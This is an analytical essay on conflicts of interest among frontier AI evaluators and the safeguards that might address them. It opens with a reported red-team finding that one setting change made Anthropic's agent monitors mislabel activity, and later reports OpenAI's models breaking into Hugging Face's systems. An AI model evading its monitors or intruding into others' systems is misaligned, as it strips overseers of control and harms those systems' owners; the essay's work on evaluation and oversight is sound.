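An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to examine its internal systems. METR's first trial at Anthropic, in March 2026, shows how valuable that access is. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing a single software setting caused these systems to mislabel an agent's activity, which made them much less likely to monitor it. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

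Frontier evaluators are scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that Apollo Research had only 15 to 20 staff. Many specialists own valuable shares in developers, readers seldom see the evidence behind a report, and the worst harms could cost far more than any insurance policy would pay. These conditions make some familiar safeguards expensive and others nearly useless.

### Who may own an evaluator?

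A ban on control would stop a developer or an insurer from appointing an evaluator's managers and setting its budget. It would cover a complete takeover, such as OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, and would be easy to enforce because takeovers are hard to hide. But it would make evaluators harder to finance, because investors may pay more for a start-up that a developer might later buy. It also would not cover owners like Meta, whose large stake in Scale AI carries no votes.

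A cap on minority stakes closes this gap if it sets a dollar limit as well as a percentage and also covers stakes in the developer's competitors. These stakes are hard to find because private companies seldom publish a full list of shareholders and an investor can hold shares through several funds. An evaluator could make its investors report their holdings in AI developers every quarter, but outsiders could not easily check the reports.

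Foundation or non-profit ownership goes further, because nobody can collect a dividend from a lenient report. Several ship classification societies have owners of this kind. An evaluator owned this way can't raise money by selling shares, so it has to live on fees, grants or an endowment. It can also remain dependent in other ways. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access in 12 African evaluation projects. It found that evaluators who decided what to test but did not control these resources were at most partly independent. Those projects were very different from an inspection of OpenAI, but METR has a similar problem because it gets free tokens and model access from developers. Foundation ownership also fails as a safeguard if the foundation invests its endowment in developers' shares.

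### Dividing the work

A ring-fence gives the evaluator its own managers and staff, which makes it harder for a parent company to order a passing result and stops a sister company's engineers from judging their own safety filter. It can also keep a competitor's secrets from a sister company that builds AI. But the parent still collects the evaluator's profits. A ring-fence also has to let safety warnings through, and the separation at ABS may have failed to do this before the Prestige sank.

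A stricter approach is to have unrelated bodies set the standard, run the tests and provide the insurance. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for licensed verifiers, which judge whether an AI system meets set criteria. Under the proposal, standards bodies write the requirements, the verifier tests against them, and regulators, courts and insurers decide what to do about the findings. A verifier may not sell advice or repairs to a company it evaluates. AIUC, which combines most of these jobs, would have to give up all but one or two.

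Under this division, someone who owned only the tester could not lower the pass mark or grant the certificate. But each handover takes time, and Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. The division also does little good if the people who decide see only the evidence the tester chose to record, so they would need access to the same confidential material as the tester.

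### Making the certifier bear losses

A minimum retained risk rule would require an insurer that owns a certifier to keep a set share of the losses on systems the certifier passes. Unlike most other rules, it addresses the conflict of interest that arises when the insurer earns premiums on certified systems but transfers the claims to someone else.

The rule would tie up a lot of capital. An insurer that had to keep half the risk on a $1 billion policy could lose $500 million on one model, so only large insurers could own certifiers of models insured for that much. A small insurer might promise to keep the risk, but if it had only $20 million, it couldn't pay more than that. A regulator would therefore have to check the insurer's capital as well as its contracts.

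For frontier models, the larger problem is what the insurance policy excludes. Trout and colleagues, who include staff of AIUC and several insurers, report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. A fault in one model could therefore produce claims from many policyholders at once. They advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at these suppliers for as long as those losses are uninsurable. This may save an insurer from bankruptcy, but finding such failures is a frontier evaluator's main job. Under such a policy, a certifier's owner could keep all the insured risk and still pay nothing when the certifier missed a failure.

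### Staff with shares or job offers

Disclosure takes little effort, but the experiments with coin jars suggest that readers discount a conflicted opinion too little. Disclosure is more useful if it leads to recusal, where the person with the conflict leaves the work. Kalkar and colleagues would recuse anyone who holds direct equity in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding every shareholder would leave too few auditors, so they would bar only lead auditors from holding direct equity and require everyone else to disclose theirs.

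One proposal would let a developer's recent employees work on a narrow technical task as subcontractors if a long cooling-off period would keep out too many people. The proposal acknowledges that a lead auditor could then be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. One remedy it suggests is to make lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

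Charnock and colleagues propose cooling-off periods mainly to stop evaluators from taking a developer's secrets to its competitors. To keep evaluators' verdicts impartial, the cooling-off period must also cover jobs at the developer they evaluated. American law has a similar rule for some senior bank examiners, who must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Such a rule for AI evaluators would make them harder to recruit, especially for non-profits that can't match developers' pay.

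Rules for individual staff do not address conflicts of interest that come from the evaluating organisation's owners or donors. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside developers continuously, and suggest that other staff at their organisation periodically review their findings in case they have grown too close to their hosts. These reviews would help with bias from friendships, but the reviewers have the same parent company and donors as the evaluators.

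### Who approves, assigns and pays?

Under outside accreditation, someone other than the evaluator judges the evaluator's ties. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to license evaluators for particular kinds of work, re-examine some of their evaluations, and stop giving new work to those that make serious errors. They report that California enacted SB 813 in September 2026, a year after the bill stalled. The law lets a state agency designate verifiers that show expertise and independence, but developers don't have to use one.

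Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which from 2028 requires annual audits of large frontier developers by auditors who are "financially independent" of frontier companies. An insurer is not a frontier company, so this wording may allow an insurer to own the auditor. Accreditation may also fail because an accreditor is reluctant to suspend one of the few evaluators that can do the work.

The main remedy for the client-pays problem is to have a third party assign and pay evaluators, an arrangement that was part of the Gujarat experiment. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a compulsory fund. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a test plan, and the fund's administrator would choose among qualified bidders. The administrator would pay the chosen evaluators as they completed agreed stages, whatever they found, with no bonus for finding more failures. A developer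 could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict but could not choose its replacement.

The fund would not have to be very large. Charnock and colleagues recommend public reports at least every quarter. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit one level deeper than current practice would cost $1 million or more. At that price, auditing six developers every quarter would cost at least $24 million a year. By comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute alone receives £66 million a year.

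A voluntary fund would leave developers in control of the funding. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta for more money. A compulsory fund would solve this problem, but its administrator would still have to check for ownership ties before assigning each evaluator.

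### A second test

Back-checks make it riskier for an evaluator to act on a conflict of interest, even one nobody has discovered, though they don't remove the conflict. Frontier developers release so few models that a second evaluator could repeat the most important tests on all of them. Repeating every audit would add another $24 million to the annual cost. Kalkar and colleagues propose reserving part of the fund for replication, which neither the developers nor the first evaluator could veto.

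Separate ownership is not enough if both evaluators have the same blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of these questions:

- Who controls and pays the auditor?
- Do the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit?
- Could anyone have altered the evidence?

The lowest of the three grades is the grade for the whole audit. An auditor that a regulator appoints would therefore get 0 if it used the developer's own model to do the checking. The chance that two reviewers both miss a flaw is

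> p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each reviewer's chance of missing the flaw, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses one flaw in ten and their misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of flaws get past both. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, about 5 per cent of flaws would get past both reviewers.

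Those judges rated text rather than auditing anything, so the figure is only a rough guide. But evaluators already rely on AI for some of their work. METR and the research group Redwood Research had AI agents do much of the analysis when they investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, although the agents were often unreliable.

The grading scheme does not fully account for ownership. An auditor gets the top grade for control, a 3, if it has enforceable rights of access and a third party appoints and pays it. That third party could be an insurer, so a certifier could get a 3 even if the insurer owned it and profited from every pass.

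A public institute could do the most sensitive back-checks. Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries and found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where the risks are severe and the information is sensitive. They recommend that public bodies take part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. This work might require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. The comparison doesn't show whether public bodies do better audits. A public institute could also have a conflict of interest, because its government may want the country's own developers to succeed.

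The institute must be able to run the tests itself. Adan and colleagues examined a 2025 international exercise in which Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing. They found no record that the Kenyan institute ran any of the models.

### Keeping access after bad news

None of these safeguards stops a developer from ending an evaluator's access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that companies can restrict even the accounts people need to use their AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* considers evaluators' fear of losing access a much better criticism than staff moving between evaluators and developers.

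Several proposals would reduce this fear. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give specific reasons whenever they refuse to share information. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make binding decisions about access and let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refused access without adequate justification. A fixed term that the developer could end early only for a security breach would also help.

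Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before publication. These might persuade nervous developers to take part, but would also let them suppress a bad report.

Evaluators need some privacy too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people cannot fully trust the independence of an evaluator who lacks adequate privacy protections. An embedded evaluator who works on the developer's laptop has very little privacy. A separate computer for notes and draft findings would help but would give the developer less protection against leaks.

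### Forbid, manage or insure?

The simplest policy is to forbid ownership ties. A regulator can enforce such a rule without proving bias, as ESMA's fines for Fitch and Moody's showed. This is a large advantage when the evidence behind a report is secret.

The main objection to strict bans is that they would leave too few evaluators. Suppose the field has 300 specialists, and 120 of them each own shares in one of four developers, 30 for each developer. Barring all 120 from frontier work would remove 40 per cent of the workforce. If they were barred only from testing the developer whose shares they own, 10 per cent of specialists would be unavailable for any one evaluation, but shareholders in one developer could then judge its competitors.

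The scarcity of skilled testers is a good argument for flexible rules about staff, but a weak one for letting a developer or an insurer own an evaluator, because the testers would have the same skills under a different owner. Banning such owners would mainly deprive evaluators of investment, which a compulsory fund could partly replace. Scarcity also makes each conflict more dangerous, since a biased evaluator may be the only one that has examined a particular model.

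The second policy, managing and disclosing ties, keeps experts and investors in the field and suits trivial ties, such as a small holding through a broad fund. But it usually lets the evaluator judge its own ties first, and a regulator may be slow to overrule that judgment. If the regulator took as long as OSHA did to decide on Curtis-Straus, the frontier model would be obsolete long before the decision.

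The third policy is to combine certification with insurance. This is attractive because it rewards certifiers for accuracy, whereas the other policies only remove incentives to misjudge. It also funds testing. FM's long record with sprinklers suggests that the policy can work if losses are common and the insurer keeps the risk. Insurance for AI agents that cause frequent, modest losses might meet those conditions.

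The most dangerous frontier models don't meet these conditions. Trout and colleagues, who favour combining standards, audits and insurance, say that the largest risks may need a mutual for frontier developers, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Each of these would move some of the loss away from the insurer, which would then have less reason to test carefully. For frontier models, insurance is therefore better as an addition to ownership limits than as a reason to relax them.

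### One case from start to finish

In this invented case, the insurer Pell owns all of the certifier Northgate. A fund called Linden owns 20 per cent of Pell and appoints one of Pell's directors. Linden also owns 3 per cent of Calder, a developer worth $20 billion. Calder pays Northgate $500,000 to certify a new frontier model.

Pell has agreed to insure the model for a $1.5 million premium, with a $50 million policy limit. It will keep 10 per cent of the risk and earn a 20 per cent commission on the premium it passes to reinsurers. Northgate then discovers a flaw with a 5 per cent chance of causing $2 billion in harm. Releasing the model now would bring $40 million in benefits, but the expected harm is $100 million, so Northgate should refuse the certificate until Calder fixes the flaw.

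Pell's group would gain $670,000 from a pass, made up of the $500,000 fee, $150,000 in retained premium and $270,000 in commission, minus $250,000 in expected claims. Linden's share of that gain is $134,000, but a refusal would cut Calder's value by 5 per cent and cost Linden $30 million. Even if Calder had to pay for all the uninsured harm, Linden's expected share of that cost would be about $2.9 million.

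| Safeguard | What it removes | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on control by insurers | Pell's gain and Linden's hold over Northgate, because Pell must sell | Northgate's wish to keep Calder as a client, and the interests of its new owner |
| Cap of 5% on stakes in both companies | Nothing, because Linden owns only 3% of Calder | Both gains; a dollar limit would make Linden sell shares |
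| Ring-fence | Orders from Pell's underwriters to Northgate's testers | Both gains |
| Separate body decides on the certificate | Northgate's power to grant a pass | Northgate's choice of tests and evidence |
| Pell must keep all the risk | Pell's gain, which becomes a $500,000 loss | Linden's $30 million interest, and $1.95 billion of harm above the policy limit |
| Disclosure | Readers' ignorance of the ties | Both gains |
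| Recusal of Linden's director | The director's part in decisions about Northgate | Linden's shares and its influence over Pell |
| A foundation takes over Northgate | Pell's gain and Linden's hold over Northgate | Northgate's need for fees or grants |
| Accreditation | Pell's power to judge its own conflict | Both gains, unless the accreditor demands a sale |
| A fund assigns and pays the evaluator | Calder's choice of certifier, and all but $170,000 of Pell's gain | Linden's $30 million interest, unless the fund rejects Northgate |
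| Back-check before release | Most false passes | Both gains from any that the second evaluator misses |
| Guaranteed access | Calder's threat to shut Northgate out | Both gains |

Making Pell keep all the risk gives Pell a good reason to refuse the model, since passing it would lose Pell $500,000. But Linden would still prefer a pass, because its share of that loss would be $100,000 and a refusal would cost it 300 times as much.

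The quickest solution is for an independent fund to check Northgate's ownership and give the work to another evaluator. If no other evaluator could do all of it, Northgate could run the tests while a second evaluator repeated the most important ones before release. If the second evaluator would find the flaw nine times out of ten, society's expected loss when Northgate hid it would fall from $60 million to $6 million. Pell would have only a 10 per cent chance of getting its $670,000, so a penalty of about $75,000 for being caught would be enough to deter it. Linden has much more at stake, so it should still have to sell its shares in either Pell or Calder.

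### Which safeguard answers which tie?

The table lists the most suitable safeguards for each tie. "Evidence" means a study has measured the safeguard's effect, though none of these studies covered AI evaluators.

| Tie | Most suitable safeguards | Basis for the match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer controls the evaluator | Ban on control | Reasoning; Boeing's employees reported pressure, but nobody has measured the effect of a ban |
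| An investor has stakes in the evaluator and the developer | Cap with a percentage and a dollar limit | Reasoning; the Moody's studies measured the bias but not the effect of a cap |
| A competitor owns part of the evaluator | Cap that covers competitors; another body makes the decision | Reasoning |
| An insurer owns the certifier and passes on most of the risk | Minimum retained risk, backed by capital; ban on control for the most dangerous models | Reasoning; the history of FM and the boiler insurers fits |
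| The group designs or repairs what it tests | Ban on advisory work for the same client; ring-fence | Reasoning |
| Staff own shares in the developer or want to work there | Recusal and cooling-off periods | Reasoning; experiments suggest that disclosure alone is too weak |
| A donor owns shares in the developer | Money from a compulsory fund; disclosure | Reasoning |
| The developer chooses and pays the evaluator | Assignment and payment by a third party, with back-checks | Evidence for the whole package, from the Gujarat experiment |
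| The developer can end access | Fixed terms and binding arbitration | Reasoning |
| Nobody knows about the tie | Back-check by an evaluator with different owners and AI tools | Reasoning; Gujarat tested back-checks only as part of the package |
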